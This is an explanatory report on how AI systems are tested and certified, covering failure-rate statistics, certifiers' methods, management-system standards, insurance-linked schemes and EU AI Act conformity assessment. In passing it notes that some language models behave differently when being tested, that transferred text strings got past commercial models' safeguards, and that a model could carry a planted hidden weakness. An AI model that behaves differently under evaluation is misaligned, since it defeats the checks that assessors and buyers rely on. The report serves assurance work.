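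The same score can pass or fail a system depending on the sample size. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must show more than 90% accuracy. With 94 correct answers out of 100 it fails, because a system that was only 90% accurate would do at least that well about 12% of the time. With 188 out of 200, also 94%, that chance falls to about 3% and the system passes. To judge a brochure's claim of "94% accuracy", buyers therefore need to know how many cases the tester used.

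A single failure proves that a system can fail, but not that it fails more often than the rules allow. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft warning system that sounds too late at a particular altitude, rate of descent and distance from the ground. If the engineers repair it, someone still has to measure the failure rate of the repaired version. The engineers can't delete the failed test and keep the 2,000 passed tests that came before it.

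### Where the calculation breaks down

The bound holds only if the tests are independent random draws from real use and somebody judges each result correctly.

Random sampling is important because some inputs are more likely than others to cause failures. For this reason, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) objects to using a pass rate as an estimate in machine learning. The objection does not apply to a true random sample, in which those inputs appear as often as they do in real use. But testers often have to choose cases themselves, buy a dataset or generate examples, and then the objection applies in full. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues used equal numbers of faces from each year of age, and they treat the formula as a rule of thumb for choosing the size of the test, without making strong claims about reliability.

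Even with random sampling, somebody must decide what to sample from. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If it judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it scores 80% on a random sample from the production line and 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but the first would badly mislead a factory that makes mostly red parts.

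Test cases must also be new to the system. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that researchers built to detect pneumonia from 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. The researchers split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training data and the data used to check the model. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients instead of detecting pneumonia. When the researchers later kept each patient's images together, its performance fell. Nessler and colleagues similarly object to using fixed test sets for certification, because once a test set matters commercially, information from it is likely to leak into training.

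Failures can also come in clusters, which breaks the assumption of independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car making several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. A first error can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next error more likely. If a tester takes 3,000 video frames from 30 drives, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which can rule out a failure rate of about 10% but are far too few to rule out 0.1%. Clustering also affects users, since ten thousand failures a year might be spread out at about 27 a day or all happen in one afternoon after an unusual event.

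Testing a system on random samples of ordinary use also reveals little about how it will respond to people trying to make it fail. An attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it, so a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses can happen every time. Attackers don't necessarily need access to the model to find one. Schweighofer and colleagues cite research in which text strings developed on smaller open models also got past the safeguards of large commercial ones.

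Scoring can also introduce errors. People can't easily read thousands of chatbot answers, so a tester may use a second language model to score them. If the scoring model misses half of the failures, 2,995 clean results rule out a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If both models make the same mistake about, for example, which medicines are safe together, the scorer will miss every failure of that kind, and more tests won't help. A scorer that wrongly rejects 1% of good answers would report about 30 failures in a faultless run of 2,995. The tester therefore has to check a sample of the scores by hand, including many that the scorer marked as passes. Firms such as BSI that test language-model applications have to deal with all of these problems, and with the added difficulty that some models behave differently when they are being tested.

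### Methods that certifiers use

TÜV SÜD announced in October 2026 that it would work with QuantPi, a German company whose testing platform estimates how an AI system behaves and gives confidence limits for the estimates. According to TÜV SÜD, the method needs no access to the model's internal parameters or training data. This is plausible, since the zero-failure bound doesn't need them either, and it is useful for a certifier whose customers can't or won't hand over a model.

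The partners will start with robots and other machines that work near people. Philipp Adamidis, QuantPi's chief executive, says that a notified body responsible for machinery has formally recognised the company's evidence. QuantPi runs its platform under a quality system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, a weaker claim than accreditation. The announcement gives no sample sizes, error rates or comparisons with systems whose failure rates are known. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that the surroundings where these robots work are difficult to model and test in full. A confidence limit covers only the conditions the tests were drawn from.

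Validation of this kind does exist for RoMA, another method that treats the model as a black box. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies, each randomly altered within a set limit. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the model would give a wrong answer.

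Levy and Perl report that researchers compared RoMA with an exact count on small, 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. In a test of typing errors in text, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. RoMA still estimated a robustness of 94.44%, when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough to compare models, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the 0.1% failure rate a certifier might want to rule out.

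Levy and Perl propose using RoMA for certification. Their example is an emergency braking system with a maximum failure rate of one per billion hours, a limit borrowed from aviation. They suggest calculating the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error. By that formula, estimating a failure rate to within one in a billion at 99% confidence takes more than two quintillion samples. The example is a proof of concept, and they say that full validation would require a real deployed system. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, fairness or inputs outside the agreed limits.

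TÜV AUSTRIA's audit method covers more of these topics. The developer must define where and how people will use the system, set minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and test the system against them on independent random samples. The developer must also describe abnormal situations, collect test data for each and show that the system detects them. The auditors expect the developer to identify likely routes of attack, consider defences and try current attack methods on the model. Schweighofer and colleagues leave attacks such as planting harmful examples in the training data to future work.

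Before testing for bias, the developer must choose a measure of fairness and a limit. Under statistical parity, a lending model would approve the same proportion of applicants in each group. Under equal opportunity, it would approve the same proportion of those in each group who would repay. A model generally can't satisfy both if the groups repay at different rates, and testing can't establish which one it should satisfy.

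Sample size also makes bias hard to test. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of 2,995 contains only about 150 of its members. Even with no failures among them, the tester can only rule out a failure rate above about 2% for that group, twenty times the limit for users as a whole. Testers can include more people from small groups, but each additional requirement gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If a system falls just short of twenty requirements, each tested at 95% confidence, it has up to a 64% chance of passing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% error among the twenty tests, but each test then needs a larger sample.

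Committees are also writing requirements for AI whose failure could injure someone. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, offers guidance but no mandatory requirements, which the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add. The first part of the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design or check safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards institute DIN. TÜV SÜD's announcement described the series as still in development. Voting and comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry.

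A conventional guard around the AI may do more for safety than any amount of extra testing. If a simple switch cuts the power whenever a person comes within reach of a robot arm, the AI can make mistakes without hurting anyone. Engineers can test the switch as they would a smoke alarm, but a chatbot that gives medical advice has no such switch.

Certifiers can also examine how a company develops AI, which is easier than measuring how often its products fail. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The certificate covers management processes at the research and development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng and does not give a failure rate for any model in a car.

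### Safety cases

For some products, nobody can run enough tests before launch. In the United States, a little over one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a self-driving car would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Its developers would probably change the software many times before it had driven that far.

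UL 4600, the consensus standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence, instead of a fixed set of tests. Suppose a company claims that its delivery robot is acceptably safe on a particular town's pavements. It would break this claim into smaller ones, such as that the robot detects people, can stop in time, and notices when dirt covers a camera. Random tests might support the claim about detection, and brake measurements might support the claim about stopping. The company must also explain why the smaller claims together are enough to establish the main one. A reviewer can then challenge the argument by asking, for example, what happens when a child crouches behind a parked car.

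UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the topics that a case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, the tools used in development, and the product's whole life cycle. Because no human driver can take over, the case must also explain how the vehicle deals with its own faults. It also covers foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors. The standard lists things for designers to consider, but they are expected to add their own. Its scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

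UL 4600 sets no pass mark for performance and no acceptable level of risk. One likely reason is that it covers many kinds of product, and a number that suits a delivery robot would make little sense for a lorry on a motorway. Another is that a company could rarely prove before launch that it had met a suitably strict number. Levy and Perl found that no major regulatory framework for AI sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and they argue that a public authority should set one before testing starts.

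A drawback of UL 4600 is that two vehicles with very different accident rates could both conform to it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes how a second standard, ISO 5083, adds risk criteria and validation measures. A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, especially if its writers and the reviewer overlooked the same hazard.

The reviewer therefore matters, but UL 4600 doesn't require an outside one. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that a company audits itself and then gets an independent assessment, which one of its own employees may carry out. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write the standard, encourages companies to use an outside firm. Companies that conform get no special certificate, and Koopman said that once the assessor signs off, only the people in the room know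 about it.

A company is also supposed to keep checking its case after launch. UL 4600 covers safety performance indicators, measurements that can show whether the claims still hold. If the robot's maker assumed its cameras would need cleaning once a week but they need it daily, the argument needs revising even if nobody has been hurt.

### When the model changes

A test result applies to the version tested. If a manufacturer changes a smoke alarm's plastic casing, the sensor stays the same and an engineer can usually work out which tests to repeat, but retraining a model can alter any part of its behaviour. Schweighofer and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. They conclude that statistical results hold only for the exact parameters tested and do not carry over to an updated model.

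This is a particular problem for a company whose application runs on another company's language model, because the supplier can replace the model without any change to the application's code. The new model may be better on average and still fail on questions the old one answered correctly. Instructions the company wrote to correct the old model's tendencies may also affect the new model differently.

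When a language model is replaced, the tester can keep the definition of intended use, the list of hazards and the scoring method, but must run the tests again, preferably on new cases. Salako and Zhao describe statistical methods that let evidence about an old system count towards a new one when the assessor has grounds to believe that the new one is no worse. Assessors usually lack those grounds for a replacement language model. A higher benchmark score from the supplier is weak support, because the benchmark may contain no questions like those the application receives.

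Small samples also often fail to reveal that a new version is worse. If an update doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test of 299 cases will show no failures 55% of the time. A company that keeps submitting slightly different versions will also eventually get a bad one through by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest testing versions in a fixed order and stopping at the first that fails, or dividing the permitted error among the planned versions in advance.

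A company can ask its supplier to keep serving a named version and to give notice before withdrawing it. The company can then test the replacement before customers use it, and record which version produced each answer. Without such an arrangement, it may learn of a change only when customers complain.

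## Certifying an organisation's AI management, and other voluntary schemes

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. This management includes assigning people to read a supplier's notices and to rerun tests when the supplier replaces a language model. Without such arrangements, a company might learn about the replacement from customers' complaints. The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so both a chatbot's maker and a travel insurer that buys the chatbot can seek a certificate.

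### What an organisation must have in place

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) goes through in turn. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its senior managers set an AI policy and assign roles, so that staff know who may approve a new chatbot or switch one off. The organisation must also assess its risks, train its staff, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. The standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same layout, so a company that already follows one of them has less new work to do.

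BSI (2026) lists AI-specific risk assessment and impact assessment among the features that make the standard unusual. The risk assessment covers threats to the organisation's goals for using AI, while the impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. If the travel insurer's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they are covered, the insurer may have to pay claims it never priced, and this risk belongs in the risk assessment. The impact assessment should consider the customer who has an operation abroad and then has to pay for it.

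The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures for dealing with its risks. An annex to the standard lists 38, on subjects such as data, the life cycle of an AI system and dealings with suppliers. Not all of them are compulsory. The organisation decides which controls it needs for its own risks, checks them against the list for omissions, and adds others if necessary. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for using or leaving out each control. The insurer, which trains no models, might leave out a control on acquiring training data. Management must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

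Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls. A buyer learns more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate, and should ask to see it.

When something goes wrong, the standard requires corrective action as well as a repair. Suppose the insurer's chatbot quotes last year's prices because nobody loaded the new documents. Loading them fixes the answers, but the insurer must also find out why nobody loaded them, check whether its other systems have the same weakness, and later review whether the remedy worked.

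### From the document stage to renewal

The audit has two stages, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In stage 1, auditors review the documents and the design of the management system. They might read the insurer's policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and check that the insurer has already audited itself. The insurer can fix any large gaps before stage 2.

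In stage 2, auditors examine whether the system works in practice. They usually visit the organisation, although they can do some of the work remotely. They interview staff and follow samples through the records. For example, an auditor might pick three of the year's 40 chatbot releases and trace each from the first request to the test results and final approval. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, companies that build their own language models often keep such records in issue-tracking software, where staff tag features that may affect compliance. Much of the evidence may therefore be tickets in that software.

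If the company doesn't meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. A missing signature on one release would probably be a minor nonconformity. If the insurer had never assessed the impact of its main chatbot, that would be a major one, because it casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

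The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year that covers only part of the management system. According to StartISO's *Module 5*, an anonymous training page, companies have 90 days to deal with a minor nonconformity found in a surveillance audit. The certifier can suspend the certificate if it finds a major nonconformity or if the company refuses to cooperate with auditors. Before the three years are up, the certifier audits the whole management system again and decides whether to renew the certificate.

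### Rules for the auditors

An experienced factory auditor may know very little about machine learning. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifying AI management is a new market and that its auditors need specific competence criteria. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, sets these criteria. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers.

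The final draft from early 2025 (ISO, 2025) requires a certifier to define what its people need to know for each job, including choosing the audit team, auditing, and deciding whether to certify. The team must understand the client's "technical area", which can be a field of AI such as image recognition, a use such as fraud detection, or both. No single auditor needs all the required knowledge, as long as the team has it collectively.

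An annex sets out how to calculate the length of an audit. The certifier starts from the number of people who work on the organisation's AI systems at any point in the life cycle, then adjusts for other factors. The adjustments matter because three engineers can run a chatbot that millions of people use, so headcount is a poor guide to possible harm.

The draft bars a certifier from selling an ISO/IEC 42001 client consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses, check whether a client is ready for an audit, and point out where the client could improve. For example, an auditor could tell the insurer that nobody reads its supplier's notices, but couldn't recommend a specific fix.

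Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. The draft specifies that this covers damage from organisational failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

A product certifier can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence to avoid repeating work, but it still has to evaluate the product.

### Who holds certificates, and for what

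Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had accredited certification for its AI management system. The company describes the certification as independent validation that it has a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the certificate. The original audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the auditors did not have the final version of its rules.

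The certificate held by ServiceNow, a business software company, covers only the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools that run on its own or other companies' models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, holds a certificate from Schellman that covers only the services listed on it. AWS tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", although its certificate may make it easier for them to get their own. If the insurer builds its chatbot on a listed service, the insurer's own AI management is still uncertified.

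Numbers are growing, but from a small base. By July 2026, BSI had awarded its 50th ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### A certified company with a bad chatbot

Suppose the travel insurer's procedure requires staff to ask the chatbot 500 questions before each release, and to stop the release if it answers fewer than 95% correctly. The latest version scored 97%, and a manager signed the form. But staff wrote the questions themselves, in full sentences, using the policy booklet's wording. Customers write questions like "broke leg off piste am i covered", and the chatbot gets a quarter of those wrong.

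An auditor who picks this release finds a test record, a score above the limit and a signature, and may find no nonconformity. A good auditor would ask how staff chose the questions, but auditors don't normally question the chatbot themselves and count its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy, and the insurer chose the 95% limit itself. Manimbo (2026) explains in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard does not regulate an AI system's outputs or require any particular technical approach. Manimbo leads this kind of auditing at Schellman, a firm that sells the certificates.

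Defenders of management systems can reply that a test cannot catch errors that arise after it. If the insurer changes its winter sports cover in November, even a thorough laboratory test in June could not have caught the wrong answers the chatbot gives after the change. A working management system could, because someone would have to review the change before it went live, and someone else would read the complaints if that review failed. It can also reveal problems that a test of answers would miss, such as having nobody on duty at weekends who can switch the chatbot off. Since test results hold only for the version tested, a company also needs some process for deciding when to test again.

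This is a good argument for having a management system, but a weaker one for relying on the certificate, because the auditor sees only a sample. If staff skipped the required test on 4 of the year's 40 releases, an auditor who picked three releases at random would have a 72% chance of missing all four. Auditors are much better at detecting that a procedure doesn't exist, or that everyone ignores it, than that staff sometimes skip it.

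### BSI's new assessments of products

BSI now sells more direct assessments of products. It launched three schemes on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One is a pilot for biometric systems that EU law classes as high-risk. The other two are voluntary and cover a much wider range of products.

BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* would address the insurer's problem most directly. BSI tests the finished application, including the company's own documents, instructions and safeguards, against defined, measurable criteria. The tests can cover whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant to the context, whether the application produces toxic language, and how well it summarises. Testing the whole application makes sense because even a good model gives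 wrong answers if the insurer has loaded the wrong policy booklet. But if BSI used the insurer's 500 questions, it would probably get the same 97% score as the insurer.

In its *AI Risk Management Assessment*, BSI examines how well a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product, model, module or system. BSI uses the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts general guidance on risk management to AI. Both documents are guidance and contain no pass mark, so BSI has to decide how much evidence is enough. The assessment is for products that the law doesn't require an outside body to assess.

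The two schemes also have different outputs. A company that passes the risk assessment gets a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. According to Biometric Update, performance testing gives the company an evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement, but no mark. The Mark of Trust shows that BSI assessed how the company manages a chatbot's risks, though someone who sees it beside the chatbot may well assume that BSI tested the chatbot's answers.

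### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answer questions. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars, and that AI needs something similar. The company also cites UL's origins in fire insurance.

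Its requirements are more specific about testing than those of ISO/IEC 42001. Requirement D002, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, applies to agents that generate text or speech. Companies must appoint outside experts at least every three months to evaluate hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They should keep the results along with records of the assessors' qualifications and independence. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists further requirements, including:

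- testing every three months of how the agent uses its tools
- plans for what to do when the agent fails
- logs of the agent's actions and outputs
- telling users that they are dealing with an AI

A company must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse that could be catastrophic. It can presumably rely on its model supplier's safeguards if it documents them.

An assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and companies usually start with their riskiest agents. AIUC's own staff look for gaps and help the company close them. ISO/IEC 42006 does not allow management system certifiers to give clients that kind of help. AIUC runs the technical tests, while an outside firm audits the company's policies and controls. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same service.

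Another auditor, Sensiba, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, written to make it misbehave. These checks examine the product much more directly than a management audit does. They still don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because adversarial prompts are not a random sample of what customers type. A certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

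Unlike the other schemes, AIUC-1 is linked to insurance. In February 2026, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reported that AIUC had issued the first policy for an AI agent, to the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Established insurers back the policy, which covers data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations. In principle, insurers have a strong reason to get the requirements right, because they pay for the failures that a poor test misses. Over time, claims would also show which requirements predict losses.

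But AIUC may not be the one that pays claims. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and doesn't carry the full underwriting risk. The insurer would then have a stronger reason than AIUC to want accurate tests, while AIUC would gain from selling more policies. It will also take many policies, and probably several years, to produce enough claims to learn much from.

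A buyer should also check how closely its own use matches the one assessed. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, AIUC itself recommended that assurance for high-risk uses of AI reach a conclusion about the specific deployment. An agent that passed with its maker's settings may behave differently once the insurer connects it to the claims system.

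### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Object assessed | Main evidence | Output | How often repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Certificate with a stated scope | Surveillance every year, renewal every three years |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished language-model application | Measurements of its outputs | Evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement | No interval announced at launch |
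| BSI risk management assessment | One product, model, module or system | Evidence of how the company identifies and controls its risks | Certificate, technical report, BSI Mark of Trust | No interval announced at launch |
| AIUC-1 | Selected AI agents | Adversarial tests; audit of policies, code, configuration and logs | Certificate, audit report, badge | Some tests every three months; certificate lasts 12 months |
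| UL 3115 | An AI-based product or component | Documents, process audit, demonstrations, test results | Certificate and report; UL Mark with separate permission | Surveillance every year, expiry after three years |

According to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, Germany's TÜV organisations will offer a joint AI certification programme from 2027, after a pilot whose partners included the police of Baden-Württemberg. Companies will be able to choose among three certificates. One, AI Core Check, covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. Another, AI Risk Coverage, involves document reviews and site visits to see how a provider limits the risks of a particular use.

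So far, each scheme's owner has decided what evidence to ask for and how often to repeat the assessment. An international committee is drafting a common framework for designing such schemes, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the deadline for public comments. The document will be guidance, so scheme owners will not have to follow it.

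## When European law requires an outside assessor

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or UL 3115 is voluntary, but the AI Act requires a conformity assessment for some AI systems sold in the European Union. The provider of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must complete the assessment before putting the system on the market. Most providers will assess their own systems, but some will have to use a notified body, a firm that a member state has designated for this work. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

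A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of both. The uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, and the product example is AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The travel insurer's chatbot is probably not high-risk, because the law's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not explaining a travel policy. The insurer must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

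High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements are the same whether the provider or a notified body assesses the system.

### Who assesses which system

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under eight points. Points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body.

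Point 1 covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. For these systems, the choice of assessor depends on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. If standards are missing, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" that create the same presumption.

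| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in points 2 to 8, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system for which these are missing, or whose provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
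| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The EU sometimes cites a standard with a restriction, which means that following the restricted part gives no presumption of conformity with the law. The provider of a biometric system then needs a notified body only for that part.

For regulated products, the AI assessment becomes part of the assessment the product already needs. For example, medical device law usually requires a notified body to assess software that looks for tumours in scans. The same body will also check the software against the AI Act's requirements and review the company's quality management system.

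Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI to a product. But they must then also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If the product also has a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the assessment procedure in the product law applies.

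Not all AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component because they thought the old one could cover too much. Software that stops lift doors from closing on someone would count as a safety component, but software that chooses which lift to send, purely to shorten the wait, normally would not.

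### A recruitment tool and a face recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Point 4 of Annex III covers employment. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as a program that only converts CVs into a common format, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their experience and personality is profiling, so this tool is high-risk and its provider must assess it.

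Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, which fit on less than a page. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool complies. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and applies the CE marking, the letters used to show compliance with EU law.

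If the tool ranks people lower for having taken a career break, it will probably disadvantage women. The provider has to look for this kind of bias, but it also chooses the measure of fairness, runs the test and judges the result. An employer who sees the CE marking may assume an outsider has checked the tool. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the letters CE, so a missing number shows the provider did the assessment alone.

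Suppose another company sells cameras that compare faces in a stadium crowd with a list of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, which falls under point 1. Unlocking a phone with a face does not, because the phone only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. The camera company must use a notified body if no harmonised standards exist, or if it leaves out even one relevant standard, such as the one on accuracy. If it follows them all in full, it can assess the system itself.

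If the company designs the system for the police, the market surveillance authority for law enforcement, often the national data protection regulator, acts as the notified body. The same applies to systems for immigration and asylum authorities, while the EU's data protection supervisor does this for EU institutions. Even if the system passes, using the cameras may still be illegal. The Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places, and data protection law also restricts the stadium's use of it.

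Under these rules, providers of face recognition will need outside assessors most while the standards are unfinished. Once suitable standards exist, a company that follows them can do without a notified body, even though the EU considers the technology unusually sensitive.

### How a notified body assesses a system

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the procedure for biometric systems that go to a notified body. The stadium company picks a body and submits its technical documentation, a description of its quality management system, and a list of every AI system that system covers. It also declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

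The Omnibus makes an exception for some large technology companies. If a company builds an emotion recognition system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and gives the work to a notified body. The company still pays the body directly but can no longer freely choose its assessor.

The notified body first reviews the company's quality management system, including its procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. This review resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the requirements come from Article 17 of the Act. The notified body then sends the company its decision with reasons.

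Next, the notified body examines the system's technical documentation. Where relevant, the company must give it full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection. For the stadium system, assessors could check how many dark-skinned faces the test set contains and whether any test images were taken at night. The notified body can demand more evidence or more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

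That is a stronger duty than any in the public terms for UL 3115, which allow UL to rely on documents and demonstrations. It still gives assessors a lot of discretion. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, so two competent notified bodies could disagree about whether one false match per 10,000 faces, or about five false alarms in a crowd of 50,000, is acceptable.

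The notified body can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance and made a reasoned request. Its access is also subject to the law on trade secrets. These limits matter little for measuring how often a face recognition system makes mistakes, but they would matter if the assessors suspected that someone had planted a hidden weakness in the model.

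If the system passes, the company receives a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the system and gives the assessment's conclusions and any conditions. The certificate lasts up to four years for uses listed in Annex III. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again, which can be expensive.

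After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the company's quality management system and can visit the places where the company designs and tests its AI. The annex doesn't specify how often these audits must take place. The notified body may also run additional tests during them.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Fixing a spelling mistake on the login page would not count. The stadium company would almost certainly need a new assessment if it started selling its system to shops for spotting known thieves, because the system's purpose would be different.

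Some AI systems continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. The stadium company might state that it will retrain the model every three months on images from newly installed cameras, test each version on faces the model has not seen, and return to the old version if false matches exceed a fixed limit. The notified body would examine this plan once, and retraining within its limits would need no new assessment.

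Without such a rule, the company might need four assessments a year. With it, though, the certificate would after a year rest partly on tests that the company had run itself. The plan therefore has to specify what will change, how the company will test each version and what result would make it stop. A notified body that accepted a promise of "periodic improvements" would give up most of its control.

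A company with a notified body's certificate must report any unplanned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body decides whether to require a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. The recruitment company decides by itself whether a change is substantial, and has a financial reason to conclude that it isn't.

A customer, such as a recruitment agency, that substantially modifies a high-risk tool becomes its provider and must assess it. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply the technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

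The Omnibus also revised the rule for suppliers of models and components in high-risk systems. Suppliers must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, and member states can now fine suppliers that do not. A small company whose high-risk system runs on another firm's language model should therefore find it easier to get records than a company that seeks a UL 3115 certificate and has only its own bargaining power.

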